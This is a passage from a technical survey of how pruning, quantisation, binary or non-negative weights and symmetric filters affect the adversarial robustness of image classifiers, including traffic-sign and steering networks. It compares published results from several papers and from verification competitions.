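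Scattered zeros make a network smaller to store, but ordinary chips gain little speed from them. Filter pruning deletes whole filters, such as those with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Deleting a filter also removes its feature map and every weight in the next layer that is applied to that map. In the small sign network from the first section, deleting 8 of the 16 first-layer filters removes 216 weights from the first layer and 2,304 from the second. The network runs faster on any chip, but the designer has less choice about which weights to keep.

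That loss of choice lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Ye and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that pruning single weights preserved the two best and filter pruning preserved them worst. Column pruning, which deletes the same position from every filter in a layer, came in between.

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, replaced the size of a weight with a learned importance score. Their method has five steps.

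1. Train the full network on adversarial inputs.
2. Give each weight a score proportional to the weight itself, so that large weights start ahead.
3. Freeze the weights and train only the scores. In each training step, the computer switches on only the weights with the largest scores, builds adversarial inputs against this thinned network and calculates the loss. It then adjusts all the scores, including those of the weights that are switched off.
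4. Keep the weights with the largest scores and set the others to zero.
5. Train the remaining weights on adversarial inputs.

Switching a weight on or off is an abrupt change with no useful gradient, so in the third step the computer treats the switch as if it varied smoothly with the score. Suppose a weight of 0.05 is off, but the gradient indicates that including it would lower the loss under attack. Its score rises. If a weight of 0.5 is on and makes the loss under attack worse, its score falls. After enough steps, the smaller weight can be switched on and the larger one off, whereas magnitude pruning would always keep the larger one over the smaller. Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA still removes most of the very small weights, but also removes some large ones while keeping smaller ones.

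The designer must also decide how many weights to remove from each layer. Removing 99% of the weights in every layer of the small sign network would leave only 4 of the first layer's 432 weights, so at least 12 of its 16 filters would have none left. The whole network would still have about 2,700 weights, enough to keep the first layer intact if the designer removed more from the third layer, which holds 96% of the weights.

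### Pruning after ordinary training

In 2018, Guo and colleagues made the best-known case that sparsity itself improves robustness. They pruned ordinary networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in rounds and attacked them after each round. Robustness rose with moderate sparsity, then fell sharply as they pruned further, often before clean accuracy did.

They also tested two digit classifiers: LeNet-300-100, which has only dense layers, and LeNet-5, which also has filters. Two members of the team had pruned both networks to an extreme in earlier work. The last column of the table gives the average l2 size of the changes that DeepFool found. This attack repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

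| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average l2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Extreme pruning made LeNet-5 easier to fool with both FGSM and DeepFool. It made LeNet-300-100 look more robust under FGSM but less robust under DeepFool, so testing with only one of them could have supported either conclusion, depending on the attack.

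These results are mainly of historical interest because Guo and colleagues did not use PGD. Their l∞ attacks were FGSM and a randomised version of it, which can miss many harmful changes. They also noted that their CIFAR-10 ResNets resisted some DeepFool attacks because the steps after the first achieved little, which suggests that the attack was failing. However, they also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a stronger l2 attack that searches directly for a small harmful change, so the gain at moderate sparsity may be partly real, at least on digits.

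Any gain is too small to protect an ordinary network at the usual attack budgets. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks of every size fell below 1% accuracy under PGD.

Sehwag and colleagues obtained a much larger effect from an ordinary network by using adversarial inputs to choose which weights to remove. They started with VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network that had 95.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under PGD at 8/255. They used HYDRA's scoring step to remove half the weights and did not retrain the rest. The pruned network had 43.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.9% for a full network after adversarial training. Because the search used adversarial inputs at every step, it amounts to adversarial training that can only remove weights, so the result is not evidence that sparsity helps on its own.

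### Pruning after adversarial training

Most recent work starts with a robust network and tries to prune it with as little loss of robustness as possible. Sehwag and colleagues compared three ways of reaching the same number of weights with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under attack by 50 steps of PGD with 10 restarts at 8/255. The full network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under attack.

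| Weights removed | Small network from scratch | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% / 45.6% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
| 99% | 34.4% / 24.6% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

Which weights are kept matters more as fewer remain. With 99% of weights removed, HYDRA kept 7.6 points more robust accuracy than magnitude pruning and 17.1 points more than training from scratch. Much of this advantage depended on the scores HYDRA started with. When Sehwag and colleagues used random starting scores instead of scores based on the weights, robust accuracy at the same pruning level was only 36% to 37%. Filter pruning was far more damaging. Removing half of VGG-16's filters by magnitude reduced robust accuracy from 51% to 34.7%, and HYDRA raised this only to 38.0%.

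Evidence is mixed for the common claim that pruning damages robustness before it damages clean accuracy. With 99% of weights pruned, HYDRA networks lost 9.5 points of clean accuracy and 10.2 points of robust accuracy, which are similar drops in points, but the second is a larger share of the original accuracy. When Ye and colleagues pruned their widest MNIST network to the narrowest size, it lost 2.8 points on clean digits and 6.9 under attack. On CIFAR-10, the same reduction in their ResNet lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points and robust accuracy by 11.3.

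*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only 9 of the original evaluations had used AutoAttack. It then re-tested the 11 methods that had usable software, using AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows four of them, used to prune individual weights in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy listed first.

| Method | No pruning | 90% removed | 99% removed |
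|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 83.1% / 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 76.7% / 43.3% | 72.2% / 38.8% |
| RADMM | 79.1% / 44.4% | 80.5% / 43.7% | 71.2% / 37.2% |
| PwoA | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.3% / 45.4% | 76.3% / 29.0% |

RADMM, developed by Ye and colleagues, alternates between adversarial training and pulling the weights towards a sparse pattern. PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate the full one. HARP extends HYDRA by also learning how many weights to remove from each layer.

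A designer who measures a pruned network's accuracy only on unaltered images can miss a loss of robustness. At 99% pruning, PwoA lost 5 points on unaltered images and more than 20 under attack. At 90%, HARP gained 2 points on unaltered images but lost 4 under attack, so pruning would have looked like an improvement if the designer had measured only the former.

HARP's advantage at 99% suggests that how the zeros are spread across the layers matters. Piras and colleagues tested this more directly with plain magnitude pruning. Removing 99% of the weights in every layer gave 30.0% robust accuracy, while using a quick formula to set a different share for each layer gave 37.0%. That is close to HYDRA's 38.8% and better than several more elaborate methods.

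The ranking also depends on the attack budget, ε. Piras and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack to plot robust accuracy against ε for three of the best methods. HARP did best at small budgets, HYDRA did best at large ones, and FlyingBird did best only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget most researchers use for testing.

### Smaller gains from newer methods

In HYDRA and HARP, a tiny change in the scores can switch many weights between being kept and being removed. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the selection of weights more stable. In each step, it first finds a small change in the scores that makes the loss under attack worse. It calculates the score update at that worse point, applies the update, and then undoes the initial change. This favours sets of weights that still work when some of them are swapped. *S2AP* applies a similar procedure to the weights themselves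 during the final training.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ResNet-18 is on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and ResNet-50 is on ImageNet.

| Network and method | No pruning | 80% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 49.4% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18, HARP with S2AP | – | 50.1% | 50.3% | 49.5% | 43.0% |
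| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 49.4% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 43.0% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA with S2AP | – | 48.3% | 47.3% | 44.2% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50, HARP | 36.8% | 33.0% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-50, HARP with S2AP | – | 34.6% | 25.6% | 22.1% | 15.8% |

S2AP usually raises robust accuracy by about one percentage point and increases computing time during pruning by about 15%. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because the team tried six values for the size of the score change and kept the one that gave the highest robust accuracy. Repeating an experiment can also shift the results by more than this gain. On the same network and dataset, HARP with 90% of weights pruned scored 49.5% in the S2AP paper and 45.4% in the 2024 benchmark. With 99% pruned, it scored 42.2% in the S2AP paper and 45.5% in the benchmark.

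Some pruned networks in the table slightly outperform the full one, but this does not show that removing weights made them more robust. The full ResNet-18 was trained for 100 passes through the data. The pruned versions started from that network and had 20 more passes to choose which weights to remove, then another 100 for retraining. A fair test would give the full network the same extra training, including S2AP's changes to the weights.

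Pruning reduced accuracy much more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures. Removing 90% of the weights with HARP and S2AP reduced clean accuracy from 60.3% to 55.0% and robust accuracy from 36.8% to 25.6%. A harder task probably needs more weights. However, the ImageNet networks were trained for only 10 passes during pruning and 25 during retraining, with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, so part of the loss may be due to the shorter training.

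### Certified accuracy after pruning

Pruning can also lower certified accuracy. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, a method to limit this loss. CACTUS uses interval bounds, which give the lowest and highest value each signal can take as the pixels vary within the budget. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

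For each batch of training images, CACTUS makes a copy of the network and removes a random share of its weights, between 25% and 75%. It calculates each version's loss by combining an ordinary loss with one based on interval bounds, then updates the weights to lower the average across the two versions. The designer can later prune the network to different sizes without retraining, which could suit a car computer whose spare capacity varies.

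Xu and Singh compared CACTUS with SABR, a certified training method that does not account for pruning, on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy for l∞ perturbation budgets.

| Budget and type of pruning | Training | No pruning | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, single weights | SABR | 62.8% | 58.1% | 57.3% |
| 2/255, single weights | CACTUS | 61.9% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
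| 8/255, single weights | SABR | 35.1% | 34.5% | 31.7% |
| 8/255, single weights | CACTUS | 34.8% | 34.7% | 32.5% |
| 8/255, whole filters | SABR | 35.1% | 33.6% | 22.4% |
| 8/255, whole filters | CACTUS | 34.8% | 34.3% | 30.4% |

CACTUS helped most with filter pruning, where its advantage was 8 points with 70% pruning. When single weights were pruned, its 0.7-point advantage at 8/255 was smaller than the spread between training runs, which was more than a point. Even with CACTUS, certified accuracy in a further test at 8/255 fell from 22.3% with 90% of the weights removed to 8.5% with 99% removed. Training with CACTUS took 416 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR.

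At 2/255, certified accuracy rose as weights were removed from CACTUS networks. This is the most favourable result for sparsity in recent work. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar effect with another certified training method, where removing 90% of the weights raised certified accuracy from 45.5% to 47.0%. But certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Removing weights may raise it by narrowing the calculated ranges and making the proofs easier, without making the network harder to fool. The exact figures also need some caution, because Xu and Singh list one MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 95.73% and a clean accuracy of 94.85%, and certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

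### Larger and smaller steering networks

None of these pruning experiments used driving images. Studies of steering networks have compared networks of different sizes, but these networks output a steering angle instead of a class. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained three such networks on road images from Udacity, an online education company that ran a self-driving challenge.

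| Network | Parameters | Typical steering error |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DAVE-2 | 6.3 million | 0.106 |
| Epoch | 33.6 million | 0.096 |
| Adapted VGG-16 | 68.2 million | 0.091 |

Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's steering angle by more than 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. For comparison, a network that always steers straight ahead has an error of 0.207. The researchers concluded that complex networks resist attacks better than simple ones and recommended complex networks for cars with enough computing power.

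The advantage cannot have been large in most of their tests, because four of the five white-box attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average. The fifth, a repeated version of FGSM, succeeded only 36% of the time, so size could have mattered more there. A network that resists only the weakest of five attacks has little practical advantage in a car.

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), where fooling the larger steering network, an NVIDIA design, took a far larger perturbation than fooling the smaller one. An NVIDIA design was the smallest of the three networks that Deng and colleagues compared.

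Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the networks also differ in the number and type of their layers, and in the 2020 experiment the larger ones also steered more accurately. The fixed threshold of 0.3 is another problem. A network whose output varies less for any change in the picture will pass the test more often, even if it also responds too little to a real bend in the road. A cleaner experiment would train one design in several widths, as Ye and colleagues did, and adjust the attack until each network made an equally dangerous error.

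### Why studies of compression disagree

Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2018, when Guo and colleagues noted that two other teams had tested pruned networks and reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the strength of the attacks used. Piras and colleagues trace one favourable finding about ordinary pruned networks to a test that used only FGSM. Even for networks with adversarial training, they found that published accuracies under PGD were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than their own results under AutoAttack at the same or similar sparsity.

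An error of that size can reverse a conclusion. The original evaluation of RADMM on ResNet-18 gave 47.0% robust accuracy with about 94% of the weights removed. The full network scores 44.4% under AutoAttack, so comparing the two figures would suggest that pruning added 2.6 points. But under AutoAttack, the pruned network scores 43.7%, even with only 90% of the weights removed.

Reviews also combine experiments that started from networks with different robustness. In the 2024 benchmark, the full ResNet-18 networks ranged from 43.5% to 49.5% robust accuracy because each method used its own training recipe. A method can therefore rank highly because it started from a better network. With 90% of weights pruned, HYDRA scored slightly below RADMM, although its full network was 2.5 points better. Pruning lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy by 3.6 points and RADMM's by 0.7.

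Pruned networks also differ widely in how many weights have been removed. Pruning does little harm at 50% sparsity and a great deal at 99%, so a review's conclusion depends on which levels it covers. The level at which harm begins also depends on the dataset. ResNet-18 tolerated the loss of 90% of its weights on CIFAR-10 in the S2AP experiments, whereas ResNet-50 on ImageNet had already lost 2 to 4 points at 80%.

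### How far the two capacity arguments survive

The argument for fewer parameters implies that a smaller network should be more robust than a larger one with the same clean accuracy, even after ordinary training. Ye and colleagues' results do not support this, but they are a poor test because every ordinarily trained network scored below 1% under attack. Guo and colleagues' results at moderate sparsity are the best evidence for the argument. They are compatible with a modest benefit on easy tasks and at small attack budgets, but they do not justify pruning a vehicle classifier as a defence.

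The results better support the argument for more parameters. If it is right, larger networks should gain more from adversarial training, and they did on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy should also fall before clean accuracy as a network shrinks. This happened on MNIST and for HARP on ImageNet, but not consistently on CIFAR-10.

However, much of the apparent need for capacity arises during training and not in the finished network. With 1% of VGG-16's weights, a network trained from scratch reached 24.6% robust accuracy, while one pruned with HYDRA reached 41.7%, so the number of weights does not explain the difference. A large network seems to make a robust solution easier to find, after which most of its weights are unnecessary. The law of robustness is a poor guide to how many weights can be removed. Its formula implies that removing 99% of them raises the minimum sensitivity tenfold,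 yet pruning with HARP lowered robust accuracy by only 4 points. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns exact fits to noisy labels.

Shmalo's version of the law, which counts the places where a network's output bends, suggested that removing filters would do more harm than removing scattered weights. Most of the experiments agree, but a simpler explanation is that filter pruning leaves the designer fewer choices, and it also lowers clean accuracy. The harm can also be mostly avoided. In the S2AP experiments, HARP removed enough channels from ResNet-18 to cut its calculations to a fifteenth, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 49.4% to 48.3%. With HYDRA, which does not learn how much to remove from each layer, it fell to 38.7% for the same reduction in calculations.

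## Does restricting the values a weight may take help?

Restricting weights to a few values saves a lot of memory, but there is no good evidence that it makes an image classifier harder to fool. Binary networks trained on German traffic signs reach up to 96% clean accuracy, but in two international competitions, solvers found changes that fooled these networks in most test cases and proved none of the cases safe. Forbidding negative weights can give malware detectors a guarantee, but that guarantee does not carry over to images.

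### Fewer bits per weight

Computers usually store a trained weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation replaces it with the nearest value from a short list. With four bits, the list has 16 values. If these are spread evenly from −1 to 1, they are 0.13 apart, and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. The small sign network from the first section has 272,907 parameters, which take up 1,066 kilobytes at 32 bits each, 267 at 8 bits and 33 at 1 bit.

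A binary network can also run faster if the signals between its layers, like its weights, are +1 or −1. The product of a weight and a signal is then +1 if their signs match and −1 if they differ, so the computer can compare signs and count the matches instead of multiplying. With 64 inputs, 40 matches and 24 mismatches give a sum of 40 − 24 = 16.

Designers can round the weights of a trained network, but this usually lowers its accuracy. They can instead round the weights during training, so that the network adapts to the rounding. *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) uses the second approach.

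### How to train a binary network

Training needs a gradient, and rounding weights to +1 or −1 doesn't provide a useful one. A tiny change to a weight of 0.30 leaves the rounded value at +1, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which keeps a full-precision copy of every weight during training.

1. Round every copy to +1 or −1 and run the network with the rounded weights.
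2. Calculate the gradient as if the rounding had not happened.
3. Use this gradient to adjust the full-precision copies.

Suppose a copy is 0.03, its gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. One step moves the copy to −0.02, so the binary weight switches from +1 to −1. A copy of 0.80 would need 17 such steps before its weight switched. The copies accumulate small adjustments that a single bit could not record. After training, the software discards the copies and keeps only their signs, so the memory saving applies only to the finished network.

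### Rounding can absorb a change or enlarge it

Rounding the signals between layers can remove a small change or enlarge it. If the allowed levels are 0.25 apart, signals of 0.30 and 0.35 both round to 0.25, so the difference between them disappears. But 0.37 rounds to 0.25 while 0.38 rounds to 0.50, so a difference of 0.01 becomes 25 times as large.

On average, these effects cancel out. Suppose a change shifts a signal by 0.01, and the signal is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels 0.25 apart. Rounding removes the change 96% of the time and enlarges it to 0.25 the other 4%, so the average change is still 0.01. The l2 norm gives large changes more weight, so by that measure the typical change grows fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05. An attacker can do better than average by concentrating on signals close to a threshold.

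Binary signals are the extreme case, because a change from 0.01 to −0.01 switches a signal from +1 to −1. These switches can spread to later layers. In the largest of Postovan and Erașcu's networks, each filter in the second layer adds up 800 signals. Suppose an attacker can switch any of 80 of them, and half of these switches would raise the sum while the other half would lower it. By making only the switches that raise it, or only those that lower it, the attacker can move the sum by up to 80. A sum of 800 random signs is typically about 28 from zero, so many second-layer signals could switch as well. A real attack cannot control every switch separately, so its effect may be smaller.

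Rounding only the weights has neither effect.

Rounded signals have no useful gradient, so they also cause gradient masking, which can make a network look robust when it is not. Attackers can get around this by ignoring the rounding when they calculate the gradient, which is also what makes training possible. Large scores can hide the gradient too.

### Binary networks for traffic signs

Postovan and Erașcu trained their networks only on German signs from GTSRB but also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs. They kept only the foreign signs whose classes also exist in GTSRB, which left 1,818 Belgian images in 23 classes and 1,590 Chinese images in 15. The table shows the three networks they later submitted for verification. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block of a feature map.

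| | 64-pixel network | 48-pixel network | 30-pixel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | 64 × 64 | 48 × 48 | 30 × 30 |
| First filter layer | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 16 filters, 3 × 3 |
| Second filter layer | 64 filters, 5 × 5 | 64 filters, 5 × 5 | 32 filters, 2 × 2 |
| Third filter layer | 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3 | – |
| Pooling | After all three | After the first two | None |
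| Extra dense layer | 1,024 outputs | 256 outputs | None |
| Binary weights | 1,772,896 | 904,288 | 1,005,584 |
| Full-precision parameters | 2,368 | 832 | 0 |
| Size in kilobytes | 226 | 114 | 123 |
| Size at 32 bits | 6,932 | 3,533 | 3,932 |
| Accuracy, German signs | 96.45% | 95.28% | 81.54% |
| Accuracy, Belgian signs | 88.17% | 87.78% | – |
| Accuracy, Chinese signs | 81.50% | 83.90% | – |

The networks are 31 to 32 times smaller than their 32-bit equivalents. The first two are slightly less than 32 times smaller because their normalisation layers use full-precision numbers.

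These few full-precision numbers strongly affect accuracy. When Postovan and Erașcu added pooling to both filter layers of the 30-pixel network, its accuracy fell from 81.54% to 1.42%, no better than guessing among 43 classes. Adding one normalisation layer, with 64 full-precision parameters, raised it to 39.55%. Accuracy probably fell because pooling keeps the largest of four values, which is usually positive, so the next layer rounds almost everything to +1 and loses the information in the image. Normalisation centres the values around zero again.

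The binary networks save memory but make more errors. On the 12,630 German test images, the 64-pixel network makes about 450 errors. The 2012 full-precision system with 99.46% accuracy makes about 70, although it combines 25 networks. Some of the binary networks' errors would matter on the road. For example, they often read the sign that ends an 80 km/h limit as the sign that imposes it. Their accuracy also falls by 7 to 15 points on foreign signs, even without an attack.

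### Results from the verification competitions

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) turns the three networks into a public test for solvers. The test has 45 cases, which combine three random GTSRB test images for each network with five l∞ budgets (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the scale from 0 to 255). With a budget of 10, a pixel value of 24 can change to anything from 14 to 34. For each case, the solver has eight minutes to find an image within these limits for which another class scores at least as high as the original one, or to prove that there is none.

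Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report the first results on the benchmark in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the newest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table lists every solver with a result on the 45 cases.

| Year and solver | Proved robust | Refuted | Not solved |
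|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, α,β-CROWN | 0 | 42 | 3 |
| 2023, Marabou | 0 | 19 | 26 |
| 2023, PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 37 |
| 2023, NeuralSAT | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 2026, α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| 2026, Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| 2026, PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

No solver proved any case robust in either year. Brix and colleagues give only totals for the five budgets, but each budget has nine cases, and α,β-CROWN left only three of the 45 unresolved. It must therefore have refuted at least six of the nine cases with the smallest budget, 1, which lets each pixel value change by one brightness step. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

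NeuralSAT's result shows why that check is necessary. The organisers penalised it for 35 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even the count for the best solver, α,β-CROWN, changed from 39 refutations and 3 penalties in Postovan and Erașcu's early summary to 42 refutations in the final report, probably because the organisers had decided to recalculate the networks' outputs instead of relying on those the solvers had submitted.

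A stricter check may have caused the drop from 42 refutations to 36, so the drop does not mean that the networks became more robust. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits. Ladner and colleagues point out that this could let one solver prove a case while another refuted it, and both would count as right. The 2026 competition required the altered picture to stay exactly within its limits. Binary networks may be especially sensitive to such small differences, because a tiny rounding difference between two computers can switch a signal from +1 to −1.

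There are also reasons to be cautious about the refutations. The 45 cases come from only nine network-image pairs, each tested at five budgets, and a change that works at a budget of 1 also works at the four larger ones. The limits allow fractional pixel values, such as 24.37, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store. A tie between two classes also counts as a refutation, and ties are possible in the 30-pixel network because all its scores are whole numbers. That network also misclassifies nearly one in five unaltered signs. If nobody removed the misclassified signs and the test used the true class, there is about a 46% chance that at least one of the network's three images was misclassified before the solver changed anything.

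### Easy to verify does not mean robust

A network is easy to verify if a solver can quickly determine whether a harmful change exists, and robust if none exists. Postovan and Erașcu kept their networks small and binary partly to make verification easier. In one sense this worked, since in 2023 α,β-CROWN typically needed only two or three seconds to find a counterexample, but each counterexample showed that the network could be fooled.

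A network with binary signals can be written as a Boolean formula, with +1 as true and −1 as false, and powerful solvers exist for such formulas. Earlier work used these solvers to verify binary networks that classify handwritten digits, but those networks had no filters and only ten classes.

Proving that a traffic-sign network is robust is much harder. The 64-pixel network has more than 40,000 binary signals, too many to try every combination, so solvers calculate a range for each signal. Binary signals make these ranges very loose. If a signal might fall on either side of zero, the solver has to allow for both +1 and −1 in the next layer, and after two or three layers almost every signal is uncertain. The undecided cases may therefore be robust, or they may have counterexamples that the solver missed.

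Size alone does not prevent proofs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, about 78 times as many as in the largest binary sign network. This does not show that the larger network is more robust, because many of its cases let the attacker change only some of the pixels. The share of provable cases also depends on which images are chosen. For another benchmark, a transformer network on CIFAR-10, the designers raised this share by removing every image on which they could find an adversarial input.

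The competition cannot show how binary weights affect robustness, because the benchmark contains no full-precision versions of the three sign networks, and ordinary full-precision networks also fail at most of these budgets. A fair test would train the same design with binary and full-precision weights, use the same adversarial training for both, and run the same solver on the same signs. The results do show that binary weights alone are not enough to protect a sign classifier.

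### Quantisation combined with adversarial training

Small unmanned vehicles often carry a single-board computer that cannot run a large full-precision network. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) developed Ca-PAT for these vehicles in *Categorical-Parallel Adversarial Defense for Perception Models on Single-Board Embedded Unmanned Vehicles*. It combines quantisation and adversarial training in one process, so the network learns to resist attacks with the coarse weights it will have in use. It also accounts for how sensitive the network is for each class.

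Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, but no dedicated traffic-sign collection. They compared Ca-PAT with several other defences, including TRADES, which is adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness; LLR, which penalises sensitivity to small changes; and the Salman method, another form of adversarial training. The ensemble attack combines three of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Higher scores are better.

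| Defence | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Ensemble, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.49 | 2.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| TRADES | 23.05 | 13.69 | 9.36 | 17.31 |
| LLR | 22.95 | 14.63 | 9.44 | 17.18 |
| Salman | 21.71 | 20.05 | 12.17 | 16.43 |
| Ca-PAT | 22.33 | 19.07 | 17.12 | 16.83 |

Against a 100-step PGD attack, Ca-PAT scores 5 points more than the next best defence, but it loses 10 points on unaltered images. Against the ensemble attack, TRADES and LLR score slightly higher than Ca-PAT.

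However, the ensemble attack probably did not work properly against some of these networks. It includes a version of PGD that is usually stronger than the basic one, yet TRADES scores 17.31 under the ensemble and only 9.36 under plain PGD. If each defence is judged by its worst result, Ca-PAT leads with 16.83, followed by Salman with 12.17. But the ensemble may not have worked properly against Ca-PAT either, so an attack designed for the quantised network could lower Ca-PAT's score further.

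Even if the lead is real, quantisation may not be the cause. Ca-PAT also changes the adversarial training, and the scores do not isolate the effect of either change. The results suggest that a small vehicle can use a quantised network and still gain robustness from adversarial training, which is useful when memory is limited.

### Non-negative weights

Forbidding negative weights can stop some attacks on malware detectors completely. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in a program, subtracts 3, and raises an alarm if the result is positive. Encrypting the user's files has a weight of 2 and hiding from the task list has a weight of 1.5, so a program that does both scores 0.5 and triggers the alarm. If text copied from a well-known program has a weight of −1, the attacker can add some to lower the score to −0.5 and avoid detection.

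If no weight can be negative, the copied text adds at least 0 to the score, so the score stays at 0.5 or rises. The same holds for a deep network whose weights are all zero or positive. Increasing the inputs to a layer never decreases its sums, and a larger sum never gives a smaller ReLU output. An attacker therefore can't lower the final score by adding features.

The guarantee fits malware because attackers can easily add harmless content to a program, whereas removing the harmful parts may stop it from working. It does not cover an attacker who does the same damage without the suspicious features. Another drawback is that the detector can no longer treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless.

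For images, the guarantee fails because an attacker can lower pixel values as well as raise them. If a classifier has non-negative weights and gives a single score for "stop sign", the most damaging l∞ attack is to lower every pixel value by the full budget ε. The attacker needs no gradient and no knowledge of the weights to do this. With the 3,072 weights of 0.01 from the earlier example and a budget of 8/255, the score falls by up to 0.96, the same as under FGSM when the weights have mixed signs.

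Such a classifier is very easy to verify. No picture within the budget can score lower than the darkened one, so running the network once on that picture shows whether an attack can succeed. It may well succeed, and poor light could have a similar effect without any attacker. When every pixel value drops by 8, the output of a 3 × 3 edge filter with weights of −1, 0 and +1 stays the same, while the output of a filter whose nine weights are all +1 falls by 72. A filter without negative weights also cannot subtract one side of an edge from the other.

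The guarantee has another gap with 43 classes, because the label depends on the difference between two scores. If brightening a pixel by one unit adds 0.1 to the score for "stop" and 0.5 to the score for "speed limit 30", the change reduces the lead of "stop" over "speed limit 30" even though all the weights are positive.

A designer can restore the network's ability to detect edges by giving it each pixel value x together with its inverse, 1 − x. A positive weight on the inverse then has the same effect as a negative weight on the pixel. But this also removes the remaining guarantee, because brightening a pixel now lowers one of the network's inputs, so the attacker can again push the score in either direction.

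## Does making weights share values help?

Some designs make more weights share values than ordinary convolution does, so that the network treats mirrored or rotated pictures alike. Rotation symmetry makes some networks harder to fool with rotated pictures. The evidence that it protects against changes to pixel values is much weaker, because the most favourable results come from a test that used only the FGSM and PGD attacks. None of the robustness experiments in this section used driving images.

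### From convolution to symmetric filters

A convolutional layer uses the same filters at every position, so when a sign moves one pixel to the right, its pattern in each feature map does too. This is called equivariance. Invariance is a stronger property, in which the output does not change.

Symmetric filters also share weights within a single filter. The table shows how many weights training can still choose freely.

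| Rule for the filter | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 25 |
| Left side mirrors right side | 6 | 15 |
| Same after a half-turn | 5 | 13 |
| Same after a half-turn, with all signs reversed | 4 | 12 |
| Full square symmetry (same after any quarter-turn or mirroring) | 3 | 6 |

A 3 × 3 filter with full square symmetry has one weight for its centre, one shared by its four corners and one shared by the four positions between the corners. It can detect a spot or blur a picture, but it cannot distinguish a dark-to-light edge from a light-to-dark one.

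Symmetry can reduce sensitivity, but it can also remove useful information. The vertical-edge filter from the first section has −1s on the left and +1s on the right. Averaging it with its mirror image sets all nine weights to zero. This prevents an attacker from affecting the filter's output, but it also makes the filter unable to detect the edge.

### What symmetry costs in clean accuracy

In *SymNet*, Dzhezyan and Cecotti (2019) trained a small network with two convolutional layers on handwritten digits in four scripts. To keep tied weights equal, they summed the weights' gradients and gave each weight the same update. The table shows clean accuracy, averaged over five runs, when both convolutional layers use the same rule.

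| Filters | Free filter weights | Latin (MNIST) | Bangla | Devanagari | Oriya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 1,375 | 98.23% | 96.64% | 97.00% | 95.52% |
| Same after a half-turn | 715 | 98.00% | 95.97% | 96.79% | 94.72% |
| Half-turn with signs reversed | 660 | 97.89% | 96.21% | 96.67% | 95.46% |
| Full square symmetry | 330 | 97.21% | 94.33% | 95.61% | 94.34% |

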